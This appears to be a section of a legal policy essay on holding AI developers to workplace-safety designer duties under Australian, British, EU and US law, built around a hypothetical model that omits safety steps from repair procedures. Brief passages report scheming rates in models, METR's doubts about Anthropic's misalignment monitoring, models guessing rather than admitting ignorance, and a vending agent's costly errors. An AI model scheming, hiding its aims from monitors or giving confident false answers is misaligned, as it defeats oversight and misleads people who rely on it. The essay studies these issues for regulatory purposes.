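The case for direct rules starts with harms that would bankrupt the company responsible, because liability is least useful there. In 2024, California came close to combining specific rules with a general duty. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to implement reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). It was probably the American proposal closest to a designer's duty, though it covered only catastrophes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the bills that followed the veto and found that state legislators had moved away from liability and towards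 transparency.

The main result of the push for direct rules is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

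SB 53 partly resembles the Robens model, in that the company writes its own safety rules and the state penalises it for breaking them. But British and Australian safety law also sets a level of safety that the company's rules must reach, whereas SB 53 mostly leaves that level to the company. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made the same complaint when she and two colleagues announced a stricter federal bill: "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

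Publication does let the public, including journalists, rival companies and insurers, compare a developer's SB 53 framework with what the developer later does. A designer's duty would not allow this comparison, because the model Act does not require designers to publish their safety information.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that injured one technician a week, each in a different workshop, would never meet that test, however many people it hurt.

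The EU AI Act casts its net wider. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model, and one of the signs it considers is whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
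- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to regulators;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

These duties add to the documentation that most developers of general-purpose models must give integrators. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, so a developer that learned of the technician's burn might have to report it. But the duty to reduce risk covers harms that could spread on a large scale, so a missing step in a repair procedure would probably fall outside it unless many products had the same fault.

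### The federal proposals

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but by the first week of December 2026 it had three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

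That last point is a recent change. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a long discussion draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The version introduced in July still overrode new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version dropped this provision, and her Republican co-author is not formally attached to it.

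The table sets the proposals beside the laws already on the books.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | In force | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No approval before release, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model, report incidents | None |
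| RAISE Act (New York) | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | Undergo evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Get approval before releasing an advanced model, after independent evaluation | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators, who test models before internal or outside use | Yes, with emergency orders almost immediately |

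Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license models. Under a designer's duty, a company can sell a new press without permission, and the regulator may first hear of it after an accident. Licensing makes sense when a single release could cause irreversible harm, but a licensing office can check only as many models as it has staff for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan for federal rules, makes this point about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that would test models under that plan. It counts roughly five frontier companies, few enough for government testers to be faster and more independent than private assessors. No office could license every product that businesses build on those companies' models.

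The SAFE AI Act draft would go furthest. It would let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They also criticise the 18-month delay before most of the measures start. The draft's liability rule would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits an AI agent breaking into another company's computers much better than it fits the case of the technician, who was using the product herself and got a bad answer.

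The thresholds leave another gap. A software firm building a maintenance assistant doesn't particularly need the strongest model, and may well pick a small, cheap one that took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such a model can leave out a step as easily as a frontier model, perhaps more easily, but none of the American laws or bills in the table is likely to apply to it. A designer's duty has no size threshold, though the size of the risk affects how much the designer has to do.

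### Using the tools together

Most of these tools can coexist. British and Australian safety law already leaves injured people their other legal rights, so a government could add strict liability without changing a designer's duty. Each would also make up for some of the other's weaknesses. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability works well where companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and that regulation works better where companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. He concluded that using both is often better than relying on either alone. AI developers understand the everyday faults in their own models better than regulators do, but they could not pay for a catastrophe and would probably escape being sued for small injuries that nobody traces back to them.

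The European product liability directive shows one way to combine liability with direct rules. It presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement, so a regulator's finding could help an injured worker get compensation. Australia could do the same, but Parliament would have to write the presumption into a compensation law, because the model Work Health and Safety Act gives nobody a right to sue for a breach of its duties.

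A US Senate draft reported in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, given Washington the power to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A weak federal duty that displaced strong state ones could leave workers worse off.

Disclosure rules would be less effective if combined with a liability shield like the one in the RISE Act, because the shield would weaken the lawsuits that help make those rules effective. The Institute for Security and Technology says that holding developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would attach consequences to their other obligations, but that nobody has yet turned this principle into a workable standard.

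Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety records reduce a careful developer's legal exposure, and cite nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said so. This is true where liability depends on whether the company took care. Under Weil's form of strict liability, good records would not reduce what the developer owes, and a list of known faults might help the plaintiff prove causation. A developer facing only that rule would have some reason not to keep such records. A safety law that requires testing and sharing the results removes that choice, which is a good reason to keep such a law even where strict liability applies.

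## What "reasonably practicable" would require of a model developer

A duty to test needs a limit, because a developer could always run one more test. In Australian and British safety law the limit is what is "reasonably practicable". Section 18 of the model Act defines this as what a business was reasonably able to do at the time, after weighing everything relevant, including:

1. the likelihood of the hazard or risk;
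2. the degree of harm that might result;
3. what the business knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and about ways of eliminating or minimising it;
4. whether those ways are available and suitable;
5. only after all that, what they would cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Under Safe Work Australia's *Interpretive Guideline—Model Work Health and Safety Act*, a business first works out everything it can do about a risk, then does all of it unless doing less would be reasonable. The standard is what a reasonable person in the same position would do, so the business's finances make no difference. A start-up that trains its own model would have to meet the same standard as Google if its model created the same risk. The agency advises a business that cannot afford a required measure to give up the activity.

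### The missing step under section 18

If a developer's model sometimes drops steps from long repair procedures, the likelihood of harm depends on how often it does this and how often a missing step leads to an injury. The developer can measure how often steps are missing by generating procedures and checking them, but it can only estimate how often that leads to injury. Severity is easier to judge, because contact with live electrical parts can kill. Safe Work Australia thinks cost is unlikely ever to justify leaving out an available and suitable safety measure where death or serious injury is at least moderately likely.

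The developer could train the model further on procedures in which every safety step matters, run a second program that compares each answer with the source document, stop the model answering questions about live machinery, or add a line telling users to check the answer. Equipment counts as available if it is on the open market or if a manufacturer could make it, and a change to a process counts as available if it is feasible. A suitable measure must work, be practical, and not introduce new and higher risks. Blocking questions about live machinery might introduce such a risk, since a technician with no assistant may work from memory.

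Safe Work Australia also ranks measures by how reliable they are. A business should remove the hazard if it can, and otherwise try substitutes, barriers and engineering changes. It should use "administrative controls", such as instructions and training, only for the risk that remains. A warning to check the model's answers is an administrative control, so a developer could not rely on one to deal with a fault that the developer could reasonably have fixed in the model.

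The cost of a measure includes any lost productivity, minus the savings from fewer injuries. For a general-purpose model, the lost productivity could be large, because training that makes the model more careful about repairs may also make it slower or wordier for thousands of customers who don't use it for repairs. A checking program that ran only on technical requests would avoid most of that loss, and a developer that had rejected the extra training as too expensive would still have to consider the program.

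### Where gross disproportion comes from

The "reasonably practicable" test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, Mr Edwards died when a section of underground roadway collapsed in a British coal mine, and the National Coal Board argued that shoring it up would have cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner would escape liability only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The Court of Appeal found for Mr Edwards's widow.

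It is now less certain that British law requires the disproportion to be gross. *Edwards* was a compensation claim, not a prosecution, and predates the 1974 Act by 25 years, as *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about hearing loss in knitting factories, the UK Supreme Court revisited the question under an older factories statute. The disproportion "need not be gross", according to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*. SHP reported that Lord Mance called the *Edwards* test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute.

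HSE still tells its inspectors to apply the gross disproportion test. Australian developers could not rely much on Lord Mance's remark, because section 18 itself contains the words "grossly disproportionate".

### Departures from the design

The leading Australian decision on designers' duties is the High Court's *Slivak v Lurgi (Australia) Pty Ltd* (2001). In 1993 Zdenko Slivak was helping to build a filter tower at a blast furnace in South Australia when a one-tonne steel plate slipped off its supports and he fell with it. Lurgi had designed the tower, but Slivak's employer, which was building it, had made the supporting frame out of square. If the frame had matched the drawings, the plate would have rested on all four sides, though by as little as one millimetre on one of them. An engineer testified that diagonal supports costing about $2,000 in total would have kept the plates from falling.

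Lurgi won. Three of the judges held that a designer need not anticipate a builder's departures from the design. The duty covered matters the designer had the power "to perform or check", such as what the structure was for, what loads it would bear and where it would stand. Justice Gaudron dissented, saying that the statute required much more than ordinary care and that the other courts should have looked harder at a safety feature that was simple, cheap and effective.

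A developer could compare the software firm to Slivak's employer and argue that the firm had departed from the developer's instructions. The strength of that argument depends on what the developer has published. Lurgi had specified tolerances, which were within the Australian Standard, so the court could tell exactly where the builder had gone wrong. If a developer never says how long a document its model can reliably summarise, the software firm has no limit to exceed. And if the developer advertises its model for summarising technical documents, a firm that uses it to summarise repair manuals is following the design. *Slivak* therefore gives developers a good reason to publish specific limits, because it offers them little protection otherwise.

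The case also depended on a provision about structures, which gave builders a separate duty. A neighbouring provision on plant required designers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable forms of misuse". The model Act does not repeat that phrase for designers, which helps developers somewhat. However, Safe Work Australia expects every business with a duty to consider human error and misuse.

### Relying on someone else's expertise

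A developer might also argue that it could reasonably leave safety to the skilled firms that build on its model. Baiada Poultry, a chicken processor, made a similar argument to the High Court of Australia in *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012). It had hired one contractor to catch chickens at a farm and load them with a forklift, and another to drive them to its plant. An unlicensed forklift driver was shifting a crate module on the truck when another module fell and killed the truck driver, and a jury convicted Baiada.

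The High Court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial. It said that the duty does not require "every possible step that could be taken", and that showing a further step was possible and might have helped is not enough. Hiring skilled contractors was relevant to what was reasonably practicable for Baiada. The trial judge had not told the jury that the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that hiring them was not enough.

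A company in Baiada's position could well be convicted under this decision, because the High Court held only that a jury had to decide whether Baiada had done enough. Two judges in the court below had thought it entirely practicable for Baiada to insist on safe loading and check on it from time to time. The contractors had no special expertise in loading that Baiada lacked, the danger was obvious, the precautions were well known, and giving instructions cost very little. Richard Johnstone, an Australian scholar of safety law, nevertheless criticised the court's passing remarks about expert contractors and argued that businesses should do more to manage contractors' work.

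Whether a developer could reasonably rely on another firm to manage a risk depends mainly on which of them is the expert on it. The software firm knows more about repair manuals, so the developer could reasonably rely on it to pick the right ones. But the developer is the expert on its own model, so it could hardly claim to have relied on the software firm to discover that the model drops steps.

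### Who has to prove it

In Britain, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires a defendant who relies on the limits of what was reasonably practicable to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a worker died when the dumper truck he was driving on a farm tipped over and buried him under its load. Nobody saw how it happened. The House of Lords held that the prosecution had to prove only that the employer had not ensured his safety or had exposed him to a risk. It did not have to identify what the employer should have done differently. Lord Hope added that the Act is not aimed at trivial or fanciful risks.

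*Chargot* was about employers' duties, but section 40 also covers the designer's duty. If a court accepted that a model was an article for use at work and was unsafe, its developer would have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to keep records of their tests and of the measures they rejected.

Australian prosecutors must prove the whole case beyond reasonable doubt, including that the defendant could reasonably have done more. New South Wales used to put the burden on employers to prove that they could not, as Mondaq's *OHS prosecutions an allegation of failure to ensure safety is not enough* explains in its account of *Kirk* (2010). The company in that case won even under the old rule, because the prosecutor had not identified the measures it should have taken.

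An Australian regulator prosecuting the developer over the technician's burn would therefore have to name a measure the developer should have taken, such as generating several thousand repair procedures and counting how many left out power isolation. It would have to prove that this test was available before the accident, that it would have reduced the risk, and that its cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk. In Britain, the defence would bear much of that burden of proof.

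In practice the difference may be smaller. In *Slivak*, a civil case, every High Court of Australia judge who addressed the point put the burden of proof on the injured worker. But Justice Gaudron said that very little evidence may oblige a defendant to answer, perhaps only evidence of a simple, inexpensive measure that works. If a rival already used such a measure, a developer that offered no answer would be taking a considerable risk.

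### A worked calculation

The following example is invented, apart from HSE's values. It uses the same figures as before, with 1,000 repair companies each requesting ten procedures a week and one procedure in 2,000 missing the isolation step. That makes 260 dangerous procedures a year. Most technicians will cut the power anyway, but if about one in 870 of these procedures leads to a death, the expected number of deaths is 0.3 a year. A checking program would prevent all of these deaths and cost the developer £3 million a year.

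HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the average cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 is for costs such as lost output, insurance and legal fees. The program's benefit is therefore 0.3 × £2,264,000, or £679,200 a year, and its cost is about 4.4 times as much.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the developer would reject the program. Under gross disproportion, it would have to fund the program unless the cost exceeded some multiple of the benefit. HSE's rules of thumb for that multiple are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Its nuclear inspectors took the figure for workers from evidence HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

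| Disproportion factor | Most the developer would have to spend in a year | Is the £3 million program required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | £679,200 | No |
| 2 (low risk to the public) | £1,358,400 | No |
| 3 (risk to workers) | £2,037,600 | No |
| 10 (high risk to the public) | £6,792,000 | Yes |

Technicians are workers, so the program appears to be more than the law requires if the calculation counts only the deaths it prevents. HSE puts the average cost of an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more at £45,600. If the program also prevented 20 such injuries a year, its benefit would rise by £912,000 to about £1.6 million. The cost would then be 1.9 times the benefit, and the developer would have to buy the program under any of HSE's three factors.

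The answer is just as sensitive to the chance that an omission kills someone. If it were one in 500 instead of one in 870, the program would prevent 0.52 deaths a year, and its cost would be about 2.5 times the benefit even without counting injuries. That is within the factor for workers. Nobody has good data on that probability. HSE tells businesses to check whether a result holds when they vary their assumptions, especially when they are trying to show that they need not do something, and this result does not hold.

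In *Slivak* Justice Gaudron called the question of whether a measure is reasonably practicable a "value judgment in the light of all the facts". HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and it has no algorithm of its own. Inspectors judge each case separately, and a cost-benefit analysis cannot be a business's whole argument or undermine established good practice. If every other large developer already checked repair procedures, a court would probably give little weight to an analysis showing that the check cost 4.4 times its benefit.

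### What a developer ought to know

A business cannot avoid the third step of section 18 by failing to look for hazards. Safe Work Australia expects businesses to identify hazards before anyone gets hurt, including by assessing risks, studying past incidents and following the technical literature. For a developer, that would include reviewing customers' complaints and the test results that other organisations publish about its model.

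A business that knows more about a danger than its competitors can also have a stricter duty to prevent it. *Case Comment* (Woods, 2011), a lawyer's summary of the *Baker* litigation, describes an example from the knitting industry. A 1972 code of practice had recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels, and the Supreme Court let ordinary employers rely on it until the end of the 1980s, although quieter noise was also damaging some workers' hearing. But two companies, Meridian and Pretty Polly, had understood that danger by early 1983, so the court held them potentially liable from the start of 1985, five years before the others.

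That could discourage a developer from studying its own models too closely, if it did not also have a designer's duty to test them.

Some of what developers ought to know is already public. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, in which AI models can decline to answer. In November 2026, the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In October, it had reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Astra and Opus ran at maximum effort, a setting that gives a model more time to reason, and Carbon ran at high effort.

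Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because the figure leaves out every question a model answers correctly. Astra's 59% is therefore not the share of its answers that are wrong, and a knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still make few mistakes. For example, a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the others gives five wrong answers. A model that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 11% of the other 60 gives six or seven.

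The figures still matter for safety law, because these are leading models from the same few months and one guesses about fifteen times as often as another when it doesn't know the answer. That gap suggests developers can do a good deal to reduce guessing. OpenAI could reply that a model which often declines to answer is less useful, and that would weigh against requiring the change. But it would have trouble arguing that designs that guess less were unavailable, or that it could not have known about them.

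AA-Omniscience does not test whether a model omits steps from a document it has been given, which is a different fault from guessing. A prosecutor in the technician's case would need a test for such omissions. The developer is well placed to run one, and as more companies test for guessing, it becomes harder to explain why nobody tested for omissions.

Much less is known about the most severe risks. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate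 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A developer in that position cannot complete the first step of section 18, because it has no reliable way to measure the likelihood, but it still has to complete the third. Anthropic now knows that outside experts doubt its methods, and since the review is public, its competitors ought to know it too. Looking for better methods is a measure that a developer can take. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage yet, the conclusion will stop being valid as they improve, so a developer would have to repeat the assessment with each new model.

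### Safety cases and the risk that remains

British regulators often say that a business must reduce a risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, companies have to show this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their policies for advanced models.

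*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed because most of them begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing seriously wrong and concludes that it is safe to release. The paper points out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the planes don't crash in tests. This fits a designer's duty well, since a developer that had only final test results would struggle to show that it had considered safer choices of training data or method.

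OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept what is left as a residual risk. Under section 18, accepting it would not be enough. The developer would have to explain why it could not reasonably have reduced the figure further, and a court could disagree.

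### When the worst case has no limit

Some AI risks seem too large for this kind of reasoning. If a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, and extinction counts as an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite. No safety measure could then cost too much, so the developer would have to adopt every one, including never releasing the model.

Feakins and colleagues raise this problem and answer that ALARP eases it, because a developer may go ahead once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As it stands, this answer doesn't work, because if the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, and no cost can be disproportionate to that.

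A better reply is that the loss is enormous but finite. At HSE's value, the deaths of eight billion people would cost about £18,000 trillion. That estimate leaves out future generations and relies on a figure meant for ordinary accidents. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth about £18 million, and one that lowered it by one in a million would be worth about £18 billion. These values can be calculated, but they depend, as in Weil's scheme for punitive damages, on a probability that nobody can measure.

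Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, called estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable". They recommended that companies base their decisions mainly on what a model can do, and use limits on acceptable risk to help decide which abilities should trigger extra safeguards. METR's review suggests that the estimates were not much more reliable two years later.

Other industries combine this weighing with limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite Britain's nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Above the upper limit, the operator cannot use the cost of safety as a justification. Safe Work Australia takes a similar but looser approach.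 If a significant risk of serious injury remains after a business has considered every affordable measure, it may be reasonable to require the business to stop.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on section 18 alone for catastrophic risks. A legislature could set an upper limit, or require approval before release, and apply the ordinary duty below that. But the objection is a weak reason not to apply the duty to repair procedures, where the worst outcome is a few deaths and a developer can count the errors.

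### A standard without codes of practice

Developers could also object that "reasonably practicable" is too vague to be fair when a breach is a crime. The standard usually comes with a good deal of guidance. According to Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review discussion paper* (2025), the model laws include 27 model codes of practice, but none of them deals with designing AI models. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the regulator HSE says that in the great majority of cases it can decide whether a business has done enough by referring to established good practice, but that the judgement can otherwise be difficult. Feakins and colleagues identify the lack of industry standards for frontier AI as one of the biggest obstacles to safety cases. Car makers, by contrast, have a detailed international standard for their electronic systems.

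The lack of codes is a bigger problem for developers in Britain than in Australia. An Australian prosecutor has to name the missing measure and prove that it was reasonable, so a vague standard mostly makes the prosecutor's job harder. In Britain the defendant has to prove that it did enough, so a developer would have a stronger complaint. Before prosecuting anyone, HSE could address much of that complaint by publishing the tests it expects.

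Some good practice exists even without a code. Developers publish safety frameworks and test results for new models, and a regulator could reasonably ask why one developer skipped a test that its competitors run. A few obligations are also clear without a code. A developer that knows its model drops safety steps from long procedures should measure how often this happens, try to fix it, and stop advertising the model for that work until it has fixed the problem.

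In *Baker*, however, the knitting companies could rely on the 1972 noise code for well over a decade, even though workers were losing their hearing at levels it allowed. An Australian court does not have to treat an approved code as conclusive. A code on testing AI models would go out of date much sooner than one on factory noise, and if courts gave it as much weight as the Supreme Court gave the noise code, it could protect developers who had stopped looking for new faults.

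## Open-ended uses, modified models and shared control

A court has to decide what a developer was supposed to make safe before it can ask whether the developer did everything reasonably practicable. That is usually obvious for an industrial press but not for a general-purpose model, and the comparison with equipment designers is weakest on this point.

### What a general-purpose model is for

Section 22 of the model Act, in Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Bill* (2025), requires designers to protect people who use plant "for a purpose for which it was designed". It also protects people who carry out "any reasonably foreseeable activity" in relation to the plant, but only if the activity relates to a designed purpose or to something like storing or dismantling the plant. A press designer must therefore consider a cleaner who reaches under the plate, but section 22 does not require the designer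 to consider a worker who uses the press to straighten a car door, even if that use is predictable.

Designers must also give information about "each purpose" of the plant, so the drafters evidently assumed that a designer could list its purposes. An AI developer could base its list on what it advertises, what its terms allow, or what it knows its customers do with the model.

Advertising is the best evidence of what a model was designed for. A developer that sells its model for summarising technical documents has named a purpose, and one is enough, since the Act's wording is "a purpose". But developers also advertise their models as able to help with almost anything. Read literally, that makes every use a designed purpose and the duty unlimited. A developer would prefer to argue that it designed the model for no particular purpose, but then developers would owe the smallest duty for the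 most widely used products.

A court can learn less from a developer's terms about what a model was designed for. The terms typically ban a few uses and allow everything else, and a developer can allow a use without designing for it. A ban is better evidence, unless the developer's sales staff have been promoting the banned use.

Developers act on what they learn about how customers use their models. If a company notices that customers are condensing repair manuals, trains its next version on that kind of work and publishes the improved scores, it has designed the new version for that job, though knowing about the use would not have been enough. Safe Work Australia lets designers decide what an AI product is for, and a developer has a reason to describe its product narrowly to regulators and broadly to customers.

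A workable answer is to define the purpose by the task, not the setting. A hammer's maker designs it to drive nails, even if the maker has never heard of the building site where it is used. Similarly, condensing a long document without losing steps would be a purpose of the model, but repairing packaging machines would not. The developer would be responsible for how reliably the model condenses documents, and the software firm for whether condensed manuals are a safe way to guide a repair. No court has adopted this reading, but it fits the words of section 22 and limits the developer's duty to faults it can find without knowing its customers' businesses.

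A prosecutor might try to avoid the purpose limit by relying on section 22's coverage of people at a workplace "who are exposed to the plant", which does not mention purpose. A court would probably resist reading those words to cover every use, because the purpose limit would then have no effect. The general duty in section 19(2) not to put other people at risk is a better route because it has no purpose limit.

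As first passed, section 6 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* required an article to be safe only "when properly used", and a use that ignored the maker's advice did not count as proper. A 1987 amendment removed both rules. The section now covers any foreseeable use at work, and a court considers the maker's advice without treating it as decisive. A developer whose records show thousands of questions about repairs could not claim that it had no reason to expect them. If a British court accepted that a model is an article for use at work, the developer would be responsible for more uses than in Australia.

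### What each business can influence and control

The developer and the software firm could both count as designers, and section 16 would then hold each responsible for whatever it could influence and control. The section does not divide the duty into shares, as a judge might divide damages 70/30 in a negligence case. *Primary duty of care*, from the South Australian regulator SafeWork SA, gives the example of a labour-hire company that sends workers to another business. Both companies owe the workers a duty, and each is fully responsible as far as its influence and control extend.

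Section 16 does not create a duty, so a company with a great deal of influence over a job may still have none if no other section applies to it. Whether a model developer has a duty therefore depends heavily on whether the model is plant.

A business can have influence through a power it rarely uses. In 2013 the boom of a concrete pump truck collapsed on a building site and seriously injured a contractor's employee. Conventus Law (2016) reported that the court found the builder, Rawson, could influence and direct the contractor's workers because its site supervisor could stop or reject their methods and equipment. Rawson had wanted that finding because the regulator had charged it under the provision that protects people other than a business's own workers.

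A developer that hosts its model has similar powers. It can usually suspend a customer, and it can stop the model from answering a type of question. The comparison is inexact because a site supervisor can see the pump truck, while the developer sees only text. But a developer that reserves the right to monitor and cut off customers will find it harder to argue in court that it had no influence over what they built.

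Many business customers instead want the developer to promise not to read their data. Section 16 also counts control that a business has signed away, so a literal reading would treat the developer as if it could still read that data. The drafters were probably thinking of contracts that businesses write to escape their duties, and a court could give weight to the customers' need for confidentiality when deciding what was reasonably practicable. Still, a developer that makes this promise should expect a regulator to ask what it did instead, such as testing more before release or giving customers a way to report faults.

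Safe Work Australia's *More than one person can have the same duty* (2023) adds that businesses with a shared duty must consult one another, cooperate and coordinate what they do. A builder can do this at a weekly site meeting, but a developer with thousands of customers can't. The developer could instead reasonably be expected to run a monitored reporting channel and to warn customers before it changes the model.

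AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, make it harder to say who controls what. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act relies on clearly separated roles, which agents blur. The paper describes Anthropic's experiments with an agent running an office vending machine. Anthropic built an improved version that did much better in tests at its own offices, but moving the same system to the *Wall Street Journal* was enough to produce new failures. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

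Australian safety law handles blurred roles better than rules that assign each task to one company, because section 16 provides for overlapping duties. But a prosecutor would still have to show what each company could have changed, and the law does not make that evidence easier to collect.

### Written undertakings and acceptable-use policies

Under section 6(8) of Britain's 1974 Act, a customer's written undertaking can relieve the designer of safety duties, but only if the steps it specifies are enough to make the article safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. For example, a factory might order a press without a guard because it plans to build the guard into its own production line.

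The relief covers only the duty to make the article safe, and the designer keeps its duties on testing, research and information. Importers get less relief. For example, a British company that imported an American product could not rely on its customers' undertakings to excuse what the American designer did.

Most AI developers publish an acceptable-use policy, which lists things customers must not do with the model. Such a policy would usually fail as an undertaking because it does not specify steps. A customer's promise not to build weapons, for example, does not make the model safer for the work the customer actually does with it. A clause requiring a person to check important answers comes closer, but it doesn't identify who should check which answers, or against what.

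A developer that wanted substantial relief from its safety duties would need something more like a specification. The software firm could undertake to test 6,000 procedures before adopting each new version of the model, block any procedure that doesn't begin with isolating the power, and show technicians the manual's general safety chapter. A British court could well give effect to that undertaking, but it might give the developer less relief if the developer had good reason to think that a firm with five staff would never do the tests. The undertaking would not bind the repair company, and the software firm would still have its own duties.

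Australia has no equivalent of section 6(8), but a policy that bans a use can still help a developer indirectly there, because the ban is some evidence that the model was not designed for that use. If the developer enforces the ban by making the model refuse such requests, it can also cite this as a safety measure.

European law gives a developer's statements more effect. Under the EU AI Act, a company that repurposes someone else's AI system for a use on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants, becomes the provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a system or model. The original provider must then help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The package of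 amendments that postponed them applied from 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A maintenance assistant that only gives advice is probably not high-risk anyway.

### When a modifier becomes a designer

Under the model Act, a firm that modifies plant can become a designer. Safe Work Australia notes an exception where someone else designed the modification. WorkSafe Queensland applies a similar rule to structures, so a business that alters a design without consulting an earlier designer takes on a designer's duties.

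For certain dangerous equipment, such as tower cranes and lifts, the design itself must be on a government register. If someone alters the design in a way that affects health and safety, the altered design must be registered too, even if the change is as small as moving one bolt.

The EU uses a very different test for AI models. Under its AI Act, a company can turn someone else's general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify how much change that takes. The European Commission (2025) proposed in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot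 find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

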